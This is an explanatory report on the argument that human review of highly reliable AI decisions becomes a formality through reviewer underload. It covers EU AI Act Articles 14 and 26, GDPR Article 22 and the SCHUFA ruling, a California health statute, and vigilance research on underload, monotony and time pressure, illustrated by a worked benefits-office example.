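# Underload as an objection to mandated human review of highly reliable AI decisions

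## The objection and the terms it uses

In human review, a person examines an AI system's output on a case and can change it before or after it takes effect. Banks, employers, hospitals and public agencies use AI systems to help decide who gets a loan, an interview, a follow-up scan or a benefit, and lawmakers have relied on human review to protect people from the systems' mistakes. The best-known rule is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary of the amended Act by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III.

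The underload objection concerns systems that are almost always right. Underload is a state in which a task demands so little that attention and performance fall. The objection holds that people who review a very reliable system end up in that state, and that their review becomes a formality. As a numbered argument it runs:

1. The law requires human review of certain AI decisions.
2. A highly reliable system gives the reviewer few errors to find and little to do.
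3. People in those conditions stop checking effectively.
4. Review is therefore nominal, meaning that it takes place on paper but would not catch an error, exactly where the system is best.
5. A nominal reviewer gives everyone else false assurance and takes the blame when a decision turns out to be wrong.

Lawyers have begun to make almost all of this argument. In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, Htin argues that current laws require human oversight without ensuring that people are able to provide it. Htin adds that operators disengage when a system is mostly correct, and that a regulator who demands a task people cannot reliably perform is "effectively mandating a breach of duty".

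### An office with 50 errors a month

Suppose a benefits office uses AI to decide 10,000 cases a month and the AI gets 50 of them wrong, an error rate of 0.5%. A reviewer who handles 200 cases a day will encounter an average of one error a day. If the errors fall at random, more than a third of the reviewer's days will have none.

If the supplier then improves the system until it errs in one case in 1,000, the office makes 10 wrong decisions a month instead of 50. The reviewer meets an error on average once every five working days instead of once a day, and has no errors to find on about four days in five.

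If an AI's decisions are correct 99.9% of the time, a reviewer who approves every file unread will also be right 99.9% of the time. On most days, a manager looking at the log could not tell this reviewer from a colleague who reads every page, because both will have approved 200 correct decisions.

None of this makes the better system a worse choice. Without a reviewer, it leaves 10 people a month with a wrong decision. To match that, the older system would need a reviewer who caught 40 of its 50 errors. The objection is about what the reviewer adds and what the public believes the reviewer adds.

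### In, on and out of the loop

Writers on AI policy describe a human reviewer as in, on or out of the loop, but they use these terms loosely. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, define them by the reviewer's causal role in the decision. A human is in the loop if the process can't produce a decision without that person's contribution, and on the loop if the system issues decisions by default but the person can stop or change them. A clerk who must sign each benefit decision before the office sends it is in the loop, even if signing has become routine. If the letters go out at midnight unless the clerk intervenes, the clerk is on the loop. When the human is out of the loop, nobody can step in on an individual case.

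Psychologists who study automation use "out of the loop" in another sense, to describe an operator who is present but no longer in active control, and whose performance may suffer as a result. A clerk who is legally in the loop can therefore be out of it in the psychologists' sense, and the underload objection is about people in that position.

The distinction between gate and switch matters for the first premise because "the law requires human review" could mean a signature on every file (a gate) or only a standing power to intervene (a switch). Baum and Laux read Article 14 as calling for a human on the loop, someone prepared and positioned to intervene, and they deny that clicking "approve" on every case makes a person an overseer. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) likewise interprets the article as requiring that a human be able to override the system, not that one be present. This reading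 does not fully answer the objection. As Baum and Laux note, a person on the loop has to stay vigilant without the engagement that comes from taking part in each decision, which may be even harder.

### Underload, complacency and automation bias

Psychologists measure mental workload, roughly, as the share of a person's attention that a task needs. Young and Stanton, in *Attention and automation*, observe that automation often relieves operators of demands they could handle well, and argue that the resulting underload is at least as serious a problem as overload. But Young (2021), in *In search of the redline*, says that researchers still do not agree on what mental workload is, and suggests that underload may be specific to automation. There is also evidence that watching for rare faults is hard work. The European Union's railway agency, ERA (2022), notes that monitoring creates a high workload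 for an operator who stays vigilant, and that people find it difficult to sustain for long.

The clerk in the benefits office shows why this matters to the second premise. A clerk who reviews 200 files in an eight-hour day has 2.4 minutes for each, and so has plenty to do despite finding few errors. People usually state the objection as if having few errors to find were the same as having little to do.

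Complacency means checking an automated system less than its real failure rate warrants, because it has been reliable. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output without checking it, even when other evidence contradicts it. A clerk who no longer opens the applicant's payslips, because the AI has read them correctly for months, is complacent. One who has a payslip on the screen that contradicts the AI's figure, and lets the figure stand, shows automation bias. In a 2023 experiment that EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI, and their accuracy fell significantly on the cases where the suggestion was wrong, whatever their experience. (EDPS is the European Data Protection Supervisor, the authority that watches over the EU institutions' own use of personal data.)

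Neither tendency requires an idle reviewer. The review article *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task for their attention, which is closer to overload than to underload. The third premise, that reviewers of reliable systems stop checking effectively, could therefore be true even if underload is not the cause. In that case, relieving boredom would do little good.

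### What makes review nominal

Data protection law already has a concept close to nominal review. The EU's general data protection rules give people special rights against decisions based solely on automated processing. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), quotes official guidance that an organisation cannot escape those rules by "fabricating human involvement". A decision still counts as solely automated if an employee routinely applies automatically generated profiles without actually influencing the result.

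Influence on the result is an awkward test of human review when the system is highly reliable, because even a superb reviewer of a flawless AI would change nothing. Review is real rather than nominal if it would have stopped a wrong decision. Baum and Laux make the same point about an overseer who watches and rightly leaves a decision alone, but who would have stopped a defective one. An office cannot tell from its override statistics alone whether its review is real, because it also needs to know how many errors there were to catch.

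Review can also become nominal for reasons unrelated to reliability. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories of support. Advisers had the authority to override it, but EDPS lists excessive workloads, thin training, unclear guidelines and, in some offices, managers who discouraged or forbade overrides as obstacles. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which matched tax records against welfare claims and sent out debt notices, errors were common, and staff passed many notices without proper review because management set volume targets. McClune (2026), in *AI’s human in the loop means you*, makes a related complaint about the AI Act, that the person the law wants to be able to override the system is penalized for doing so. These serious failures of oversight don't directly support the underload objection, which is that review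 would decay even with a fair manager, a trained reviewer and a very good AI.

### Bainbridge's ironies

The idea behind that claim is more than forty years old. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist at University College London, wrote about the control rooms of process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Bainbridge argued that the more advanced a control system is, the more crucial the human operator's contribution may be. Designers automate whatever they can and leave people "an arbitrary collection of tasks" that they could not work out how to automate. The operator is left mostly to monitor the machine and take over when it fails. By then the operator is out of practice, and the situation is likely to be unusual.

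Bainbridge closely anticipated the underload objection in several of the paper's arguments about monitoring. Citing Norman Mackworth's vigilance experiments, Bainbridge argued that even a highly motivated person cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Bainbridge also argued that operators will not monitor automatic equipment effectively if it has worked acceptably for a long time, and that making them keep a log does not help, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Reviewers might likewise click an "approve" button on each file without taking in its contents.

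Another argument is that engineers install the computer because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that it is doing the job well. If human judgment was not good enough for the decision, it is unclear whose answer should prevail when the two disagree. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task", and it would be impossible even for a reviewer whose attention never lapsed. How far this applies to the benefits office depends on the kind of error. A clerk can see that the AI has misread a payslip, but it is much harder to tell from the file whether the AI has misjudged an applicant's chance of finding work within a year.

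The paper is a short argument based on other people's studies, and it concerns machinery that runs in real time. A plant operator may have only minutes to stop a process from running out of control, whereas a clerk can put a file aside until the afternoon. The points about fading manual skill and sudden take-over therefore apply poorly to office review, and Bainbridge herself concluded that people who work without time pressure "can be impressive problem solvers". The points about monitoring apply better and have held up over time. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a reassessment based on case studies from three domains, found that the ironies remained although technology had become faster and more reliable.

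The last irony Bainbridge describes in discussing operators' skills is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training that person. People who raise the underload objection start from the same observation but often recommend removing the operator, which Bainbridge did not.

### The reviewer who takes the blame

The fifth premise comes instead from the study of accidents. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) describes how the public and the press may hold a person responsible for a failure when that person had little control over the automated system involved. The analogy is to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The nearest human operator similarly absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

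One of Elish's cases is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 with a safety driver at the wheel. The car's software failed to recognise the pedestrian, and the Volvo's own safety features, which would probably have stopped the car in time, were off whenever Uber's software was driving. Press coverage nevertheless quickly focused on the driver, who had been looking down. Htin adds that Uber reached a civil settlement with the victim's family, while prosecutors charged the driver, who had been streaming a television show, with negligent homicide.

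Elish notes that the idea does not fit every automated system. When the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the manufacturer was blamed, and the technicians had had no way of knowing that anything was wrong. The article also concerns cultural perceptions of fault, not legal liability. Legal scholars have since applied the worry to the AI Act. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) reports an analysis of Article 14 by Fink, who warns that the overseer may become a "liability sponge" for failures that no overseer could realistically prevent. The benefits clerk looks more exposed to blame than the Therac-25 technicians were, because the evidence was in the file open on the screen and the clerk's name is on the approval.

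False assurance, the other half of the premise, affects people who never meet the reviewer. EDPS warns that deployers and applicants may assume a human operator will find and deal with any anomaly, and that organisations that rely on this may skimp on testing the system itself. If so, nominal review does active harm, because it displaces testing that might have worked.

### Worthless, or worth less than lawmakers assume

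People who raise the objection sometimes conclude that human review of a reliable system is worthless, and sometimes only that it is worth less than lawmakers assume. Which conclusion follows depends largely on the catch rate, the share of the AI's errors that the reviewer detects and corrects.

Suppose, for illustration, that lawmakers expect reviewers to catch 90% of errors, but reviewers in the benefits office catch only 20%. Lawmakers then expect review to spare 45 people a month a wrong decision, and it spares 10. Those 10 people still get their benefits. At 2.4 minutes a file, the office spends 400 hours a month on review, or 40 hours for each error caught. Once the AI errs in only one case in 1,000, review with the same catch rate spares two people a month, at 200 hours each. The office might well have a better use for that time, and it could say so without claiming that review did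 nothing.

The stronger claim, that review is worthless, would be true only if the catch rate were close to zero, or if reviewers did as much harm by overturning correct decisions as good by correcting wrong ones, however the office organised the work. The EDPS (2026) says in a checklist on human intervention that how well oversight works depends significantly on its design and implementation, which fits the weaker conclusion. Ben Green (2022) comes closer to the stronger one, arguing in a critique of oversight policies that people cannot perform the functions such policies assign to them.

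The next section covers the first premise and what the law actually requires. The section after that covers the second premise and distinguishes underload from monotony and time pressure. Three sections then test the third premise, that people stop checking effectively, by examining the rarity of errors, long experience with reliable automation, and the reviewer's incentives. The fourth premise, that review is nominal where the system is best, depends on whether reviewers correct more decisions than they spoil and whether a better design can keep review real. Possible designs include planting known errors, passing only doubtful cases to people, having them decide before they see the AI's answer, and auditing samples. The report returns to false assurance and misplaced blame when it considers whether to keep, narrow or replace the duty to review each decision.

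## What the law asks of a human reviewer

The objection's first premise, that the law requires human review of certain AI decisions, is only partly true of the AI Act. For most high-risk systems, the Act requires that a person be able to monitor, override and stop the system, but it doesn't specify how many individual decisions that person must review. Some narrower rules come closer to requiring review of every case, including the Act's provision on biometric identification, the EU's data protection law and a California statute on health insurance.

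### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

The Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. In the running example, the supplier of the AI is the provider and the benefits office is the deployer. The European Commission's online overview of the law, *AI Act*, lists hiring tools, credit scoring and some systems that control access to public services among the high-risk uses. A system that decides who receives a benefit would almost certainly count as high-risk.

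The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text, which has five paragraphs. Under the first, the provider must design the system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. Under the second, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, particularly those that persist despite the Act's other requirements. Human oversight is therefore partly a backstop for requirements on matters such as data quality and accuracy.

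The third paragraph requires oversight measures "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use" of the system. The provider can build them into the product or specify them for the deployer to carry out. The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, so a system that errs less often carries less risk, other things being equal. If the supplier cuts the office's errors from 50 a month to 10, the office could cite this paragraph to argue for lighter oversight, although each wrong refusal would be as serious as before for the person refused. The law therefore does not clearly require the same scrutiny however reliable the system becomes.

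The fourth paragraph is the core of the article. The provider must supply the system in such a way that the people who oversee it are able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output (automation bias);
- interpret the output correctly;
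- decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or bring it to a safe halt with a "stop" button or something similar.

These are all abilities, and a clerk could have them all without opening a file that day. The fourth comes closest to case review, because "in any particular situation" refers to individual decisions. But the power to override any decision does not imply a duty to examine each one, and "reverse" suggests that the correction may come after the decision has taken effect.

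The *Human oversight guideline* (2025), a non-binding guide from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, says the ability to intervene in every decision cycle is in many cases "not possible or desirable", though it recommends a human presence at some point in the process. One of its two worked examples is an automated system for granting aid to families. The officials in charge receive information on whether the system follows the aid policy, how accurate its predictions have been, and whether similar families get similar results. They can also see the details of each decision, but most of the supervision the guide describes concerns patterns across decisions.

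The word "effectively" in the first paragraph of Article 14 limits how far an office can take this. If the AI sent out 10,000 letters a month and nobody opened a file, the office would struggle to show that anyone could detect an anomaly. The article therefore requires some examination of the system's work, but doesn't specify how much.

Many high-risk systems only make recommendations, and a person makes each decision. The fourth paragraph of Article 14 specifically mentions these systems in its provision on automation bias. In an office that uses one, a clerk sees every case, and the underload objection applies in full. But the clerk is there because the office chose that arrangement or some other law requires it, and Article 14 would usually allow the office to arrange the work differently.

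### Two people for each biometric match

The exception is the fifth paragraph, which covers remote biometric identification, such as comparing faces on camera with a database. The deployer may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. This duty to review each case applies even if the system produces very few false matches.

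Suppose the benefits office has a second clerk review the same decisions, and each clerk independently catches 20% of the AI's errors. Both would miss a given error 64% of the time, so together they would catch 18 of the 50 errors instead of 10. The office would pay for twice as many hours of review. In practice the gain would probably be smaller, because an error that is hard for one clerk to see is often hard for the other.

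The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it would be disproportionate under EU or national law, even though a false match in these fields can do a person great harm.

### The deployer's side

The European Commission's *Article 26* lists the deployer's duties. The benefits office would have to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". It would have to monitor the system, report serious incidents to the provider and the authorities, and suspend use if it had reason to think the system posed a risk as defined in the Act. It would also have to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it uses the system. The 2026 amendments did not change the opening paragraphs on instructions and staffing,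 according to the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*.

Article 26 does not limit how many files a clerk may handle in a day or how long a clerk may work without a break, and it does not require deployers to tell clerks which errors they missed. It expressly leaves deployers free to organise their resources. A lawyer could argue that "necessary support" includes enough time to read a file, but an office that gave its clerks 2.4 minutes per file would break no explicit rule.

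One sentence in the article concerns individual decisions. When police use biometric identification on recorded material, they may not take a decision with adverse legal effects on a person based solely on the system's output. Even here, the law does not specify how much the human reviewer must contribute to the decision.

### Why awareness is hard to enforce

Over-reliance is the only thing Article 14 mentions that can weaken a reviewer's checking. The article does not mention low workload or the difficulty of spotting very rare errors. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that automation bias is the only psychological bias in the Act and, to their knowledge, the first cognitive bias that any EU law has mentioned explicitly. They found little in the legislative history to explain why lawmakers chose it. They quote a European Parliament opinion that went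 further than the final text, referring to experiments and warning that relying on a human in the loop to correct a system is "not feasible in all cases".

The provider's duty is to enable people to "remain aware" of automation bias, which is a state of mind. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will treat this as a duty to notify, which they could meet with a paragraph in the manual. They reject that reading because the article requires oversight to be effective. In their view, if the bias occurs, that could itself be evidence that the provider failed in its duty, and the provider could face a substantial fine.

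Someone would then have to prove that the bias occurred. If a clerk approved a decision in which the AI had misread a payslip, the clerk may have trusted the AI too much, but may equally have been tired or have misread the payslip in the same way. A single decision is rarely enough to tell. Psychologists establish automation bias through experiments, and re-enacting an office's work as an experiment would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to depend on expert witnesses, who could examine the working conditions and look for signs of inattention in the time stamps. A log of 200 approvals at three seconds each would be strong evidence of inattention, but 2.4 minutes each would not show that anyone had read the files.

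High reliability makes proof even harder. In the benefits office, a full-time clerk encounters about 20 errors in a month of 20 working days. After the supplier's improvement, the number falls to four. An inspector who wanted to see how a clerk had handled 20 errors would then need five months of files, and would first have to find the errors by some other means.

Sometimes there is no agreed right answer to compare with the clerk's. Laux and Ruschemeier describe a hiring system whose provider treats it as fair if every group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's. The system invites three of ten women and four of ten men, a ratio of 75%. That is unfair by the provider's standard, but the person overseeing the system might reasonably judge the selection fair, and EU discrimination law might not follow the provider's threshold. It would be hard to say whether an overseer who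 accepted the result had shown automation bias. This is less of a problem in a benefits office, where many errors are clear factual mistakes.

The duty also falls mainly on the wrong party, the provider. Providers control the interface and the instructions, but deployers control workload, training, accountability and the working environment, which research also links to automation bias. Article 26 does not mention the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the "competence" and "training" it requires should be read together with Article 14, so that deployers must also make their staff aware of the bias. They call this reading plausible, but courts need not accept it. Even if a court did, a duty to raise awareness would not obviously cover how work is distributed, because a lighter caseload can reduce the bias without making anyone more aware of it.

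Regulators also struggle to assess human review before anything has gone wrong. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) observes that traditional compliance testing cannot easily address a requirement for effective oversight. An inspector can confirm that the office appointed and trained a reviewer, but *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* calls such procedure a poor proxy for the ability to override the system when it matters. AESIA suggests one practical measure, a "forced error mode" that tests how far users trust the system. It also interprets the awareness duty as a reminder that final responsibility rests with users, which does more to assign blame than to help anyone notice an error.

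### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives organisations a stronger reason to involve a person in each case. Its Article 22 prohibits wholly automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. The law firm TLT's *SCHUFA case CJEU rules on scope of Article 22* lists three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, the person has explicitly consented, or EU or national law allows it. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains that the EU's Court of Justice treats the article as a prohibition in principle, which applies without anyone having to invoke it.

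A benefits office could automate its decisions if national law authorised this with suitable safeguards. Without such a law, its safest course would be to have a clerk review the AI's decisions, so that they are no longer solely automated. Article 22 can therefore make reviewing 10,000 files a condition of using the system, even though it does not directly order that review.

Where an organisation relies on a contract or on consent, the person affected can still demand human intervention and contest the decision. This kind of review covers only the decisions people challenge. Errors should be more common among these than among decisions in general, because people challenge decisions they believe are wrong. But it misses errors in a person's favour, which nobody contests, and errors that people have good grounds to contest but never do.

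The European data protection authorities' joint guidelines, which rule out fabricated human involvement, also require the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision and to consider all the relevant data. A clerk would find it hard to consider all the data in a long file in 2.4 minutes. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied similar reasoning to Uber's decisions to deactivate drivers' accounts. It found that the role of Uber's staff was little more than symbolic and treated the decisions as automated.

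The leading judgment is the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied a score predicting how likely she was to repay. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It relied on the German court's description of the facts, in which an insufficient score led to refusal "in almost all cases" (Verfassungsblog, 2023). It was also concerned that a narrower reading would deprive applicants of rights that come with Article 22, such as information about the logic behind the decision.

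This reasoning creates a difficulty for reviewers of highly reliable systems, because even a conscientious clerk will agree with such a system in almost all cases. The judgment does not necessarily apply to such a clerk, since it concerned a score that one company passed to another, and the Court was not asked about a reviewer who had independently studied the evidence. Still, an office that wanted to rely on its reviewers would need to show how they reach their decisions, because their rate of agreement with the AI would count against the office.

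Compliance with the AI Act does not guarantee compliance with the GDPR. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude from the SCHUFA ruling that a provider and a deployer could meet the AI Act's duties on awareness and staffing while the decision still counted as automated under Article 22 of the GDPR. The AI Act regulates how they design and organise oversight, whereas the Court looked at the whole process that led to the refusal of credit.

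### A law that requires a person to decide

California law leaves less room for interpretation. Section 1367.01 of the state's Health and Safety Code, as amended from January 2025, governs health plans that use AI to judge whether treatment is medically necessary. The AI tool may not deny, delay or modify care based on medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may make that determination, and they must consider the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's medical history and the individual circumstances. A plan cannot satisfy the statute with a stop button or a monthly audit, however accurate its AI, so the first premise of the underload objection is true here.

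The ban on decisions by AI covers only outcomes that go against the patient, so a plan can apparently let a tool approve requests. Under a similar rule in the benefits office, clerks would have to decide only the refusals. If those made up 2,000 of the 10,000 monthly decisions, the 400 hours that the office now spends on review would allow 12 minutes a file instead of 2.4. That would ease the time pressure, but errors might be as rare among refusals as among all decisions, and no clerk would see a benefit that the AI had wrongly granted.

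Most countries that require human involvement in AI-driven decisions have rules less specific than the AI Act's. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* names Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa as places that already have such rules, which are otherwise similar to the Act's.

### The timetable and the missing details

The AI Act's duties on high-risk systems do not yet apply. Those for the uses in Annex III, including public benefits, were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The Council of the EU adopted it on 29 June 2026, according to Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*, and it entered into force on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* (2026). The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated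 October 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in regulated products. Until the Annex III duties apply, the GDPR is the main source of pressure on a European benefits office to keep people involved in its decisions.

One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act, so the standards will largely determine what oversight means in practice. The European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, missed deadlines in April and August 2025. That October, CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced an exceptional procedure that lets AI standards skip the final formal vote if the public consultation goes well. The European Parliament timeline lists only one harmonised standard by October 2026, on quality management.

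The standard prEN 18229-1 was originally meant to cover logging, transparency and human oversight. The draft that went out for consultation in May 2026, CEN and CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), covers only logging. Human oversight now has its own draft, prEN 18229-3, which DIN, the German standards body, published as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). DIN accepted comments on it until 7 October 2026.

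The draft's table of contents divides oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention triggered by alerts, and continuous monitoring. None of these necessarily requires a person to examine each decision before it takes effect. One heading covers testing for automation bias, which suggests more than a warning in a manual. Another covers "overload and conflict", but no heading mentions underload.

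The Commission's guidelines on which systems count as high-risk are also unfinished, with a draft issued in May 2026 (European Commission, *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles*, 2026). They will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. They matter here because the Act exempts some Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, and a provider might hope to qualify by having a person review the AI's output. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, the draft rules this out if that person cannot actually overturn the output. Laux and Ruschemeier still see a weakness, because providers assess for themselves whether they qualify, and a system that only supports a human decision can sway it through automation bias.

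The Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026). It has promised separate guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems and on the duties of providers and deployers. Those separate guidelines could specify how many of its 10,000 files a benefits office must have someone read.

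## Underload, monotony and time pressure as separate causes

In the benefits office, clerks would approve 99.5% of the AI's decisions if they corrected all 50 of its monthly errors and changed nothing else, or if they corrected only 10 errors and wrongly overturned 40 correct decisions. We therefore can't tell from the approval rate whether review is failing, or why. If it is failing, the clerks may have too little to do, may have been doing the same thing for too long, or may have too little time for each file. The objection's second premise assumes that they have too little to do.

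### What varies in each case

Underload depends on how demanding the work is. In an office, that depends mainly on how hard each file is to check and, when business is slow, on how often files arrive.

Monotony depends on how long the work stays the same. Here the word means the sameness of the work itself. The international standard on mental workload, reproduced by the EU's railway agency (ERA) in *Monotony*, instead uses it for a slowly developing state of drowsiness, with fluctuating performance, that often accompanies long, uniform, repetitive tasks. The standard also gives a practical way to recognise the effects. According to ERA's *Fatigue-like states*, states that result from a lack of variety disappear quickly when the task or the surroundings change, whereas mental fatigue does not.

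Time pressure depends on how much time is available compared with how much a competent check needs. The clerk's 2.4 minutes per file could therefore be too much or too little. If a competent check takes one minute, 200 files take three hours and 20 minutes of an eight-hour day, and the clerk may well be underloaded. If it takes six minutes, the same files need 20 hours, and the clerk has to skip most of the work. The files could be equally monotonous in both cases.

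Experiments have separated monotony from underload. In the doctoral thesis *Monotony*, Dunn gave 40 people a monotonous computer task that was either mentally demanding or undemanding. The two versions felt much the same to participants, but performance was better on the demanding one. Dunn and Williamson (2012), in *Driving monotonous routes in a train simulator*, then compared two highly monotonous train journeys that differed only in how much thought they required. Even a small increase in mental demand protected performance, and Dunn's thesis reports that the benefit lasted for more than two hours of driving.

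If the same holds in an office, asking clerks whether they are bored will not reveal whether they are underloaded. But the remedy may not be dependable. In a later simulator experiment, 60 drivers faced either ordinary speed signs or signs that required a calculation, and the calculation gave no protection.

### Whether watching bores people or exhausts them

Psychologists have long disagreed about why people detect fewer rare signals the longer they keep watch, a pattern known as the vigilance decrement. Some think watching under-stimulates people. In the mindlessness version, repetition turns the task into a routine that people do without paying attention. In the mind-wandering version, their attention moves from the task to their own thoughts. Others think watching exhausts people, because concentrating on a display where little happens is hard work and uses up a limited mental capacity.

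Grier, Warm and colleagues (2003) tested the mindlessness theory in *The Vigilance Decrement Reflects Limitations in Effortful Attention, Not Mindlessness*. They had 64 students act as quality inspectors in an electronics factory. For 50 minutes, the students saw an image of a part every three seconds, and one part in 20 was faulty. Half the students pressed a key for each faulty part. The other half pressed a key for each good part and did nothing for faulty ones, much as a clerk clicks "approve" on file after file. If routine approval makes people mindless, the students who approved parts should have found the work less demanding and thought about it less.

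Both groups of students detected fewer faulty parts as time went on, and both rated the workload near the upper end of the scale, far above the rating that other students gave to sorting playing cards. Thoughts about how well they were doing increased by similar amounts in the two groups. Detection declined less over the session among the students who approved parts, but they wrongly rejected 15.8% of good parts, compared with 3.0% in the other group.

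*Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* (Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews, 2008) reviews several kinds of evidence for the view that sustained watching exhausts people. People consistently rate the workload of watching as high, and higher still when the task requires more mental processing. They also become less engaged and more distressed, especially on difficult tasks. Ultrasound measurements show that blood flow in the brain changes as performance falls.

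This evidence against boredom is weaker than it looks, because a person struggling to stay interested may also report hard work and distress. *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue* (Chong and Baldwin, 2021) adds that researchers have never agreed on what the depleted "resources" are, and that a change in blood flow does not show that the brain has used up its energy. In support of the under-stimulation view, *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which people performed worse on an undemanding task than when they had two tasks at once, and others in which more engaging or varied tasks improved performance.

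Many researchers reconcile the two views with an inverted U, in which performance is best at a moderate workload and falls off on either side. Chong and Baldwin write that some researchers link underload to "passive" fatigue and overload to "active" fatigue. Air traffic control seems to fit the curve, since the National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997) notes reports of operational errors at both high and low workload. Hemmerich and colleagues cite an experiment in which performance fell over time at low and high mental load but held steady at moderate load, although the result does not always replicate. In the benefits office, a falling catch rate could therefore mean that the clerks have too much work or too little.

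Another possibility is that people's capacity to pay attention stays constant but they gradually lose control over where they direct it. Thomson, Besner and Smilek (2015) develop this idea in *A Resource-Control Account of Sustained Attention*, where mind-wandering is the default and staying on task requires continual control. A reviewer late in a shift would then still be able to check a file properly, but would be less likely to do so. Hemmerich and colleagues note that the account still needs much more testing.

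The two main views of why reviewers miss errors lead to different predictions. If the cause is under-stimulation, reviewers should miss more errors on quiet days, and harder or more frequent files should help. If it is exhaustion, they should miss more on busy days, and rest or a screen that makes errors easier to see should help. Grier and colleagues argued that if mindlessness were the explanation, managers could do little short of fully automating the job or punishing lapses. That seems too pessimistic, because varying the work is an obvious thing to try.

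### What happens at airport checkpoints

A study of airport baggage screening tested these predictions outside the laboratory. EU rules limit continuous screening of X-ray images to 20 minutes. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023), in *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, followed 41 screeners at an international airport for four months and let 22 of them continue for up to an hour. The airport's software added fictional threats to the X-ray images of real bags, so the researchers knew which threats the screeners had missed.

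The share of threats that these 22 screeners found fell significantly during a session only when they were handling many images a minute, not when the workload was low or average. Buser and colleagues point out that under-stimulation should have produced the opposite result. Exhaustion does not fully explain the findings either, because the screeners worked faster as time went on and sent fewer bags for a manual search. The researchers' explanation is that people under pressure change how they work to save effort.

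They also describe an earlier airport study by Meuter and Lacherez with a similar result. Among screeners who handled more than 5.4 images a minute, the detection rate dropped from 94% to 87% after half an hour, while it stayed stable among those who handled fewer.

These studies suggest that people can do a dull visual task for more than half an hour without getting worse at it. *Why stop after 20 minutes?* (Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2020) also found no decline over 60 minutes of a simulated task, with or without breaks, although breaks reduced distress. But the screeners who worked the longer sessions in the 2023 study averaged about seven images a minute, so the results are weak evidence about a reviewer who has almost nothing to do. They could also stop when they felt tired, which a clerk with a daily quota can't always do. The differences between individual screeners were much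 larger than the effects of workload and time.

### Signs and remedies

The table lists what an office might see under each cause, and what it might see when its reviewers are doing well. The entries are inferred from this research and have not been validated as a test.

| Sign | Underload | Monotony | Time pressure | Good review of a good system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time per case | Well below the time available | Adequate at first, then shorter or more erratic | All the time available, but less than a proper check needs | Enough for a proper check, and longer for difficult files |
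| Trend over a shift | Worst in quiet periods | Worse the longer the task stays the same, with quick recovery after a change | Worst when the queue is long | Steady catch rate, even if the pace quickens |
| Effect of more cases | Helps, up to a point | Little help if they are all alike | Makes it worse | None until time runs short |
| Effect of more time per case | Little or none, and may make it worse | Little | Helps | Little |
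| Reported workload | Low | Low or high | High | Moderate |
| Remedy | More demanding work | Varied cases, job rotation or breaks | Fewer cases or more staff | None needed |

Reported workload is the least reliable sign. A low rating suggests underload, but a high one could come from a clerk who is rushed or one who is struggling to concentrate on identical files. Time stamps are more useful once the office knows how long a proper check takes, for example from timing experienced clerks on a sample of files.

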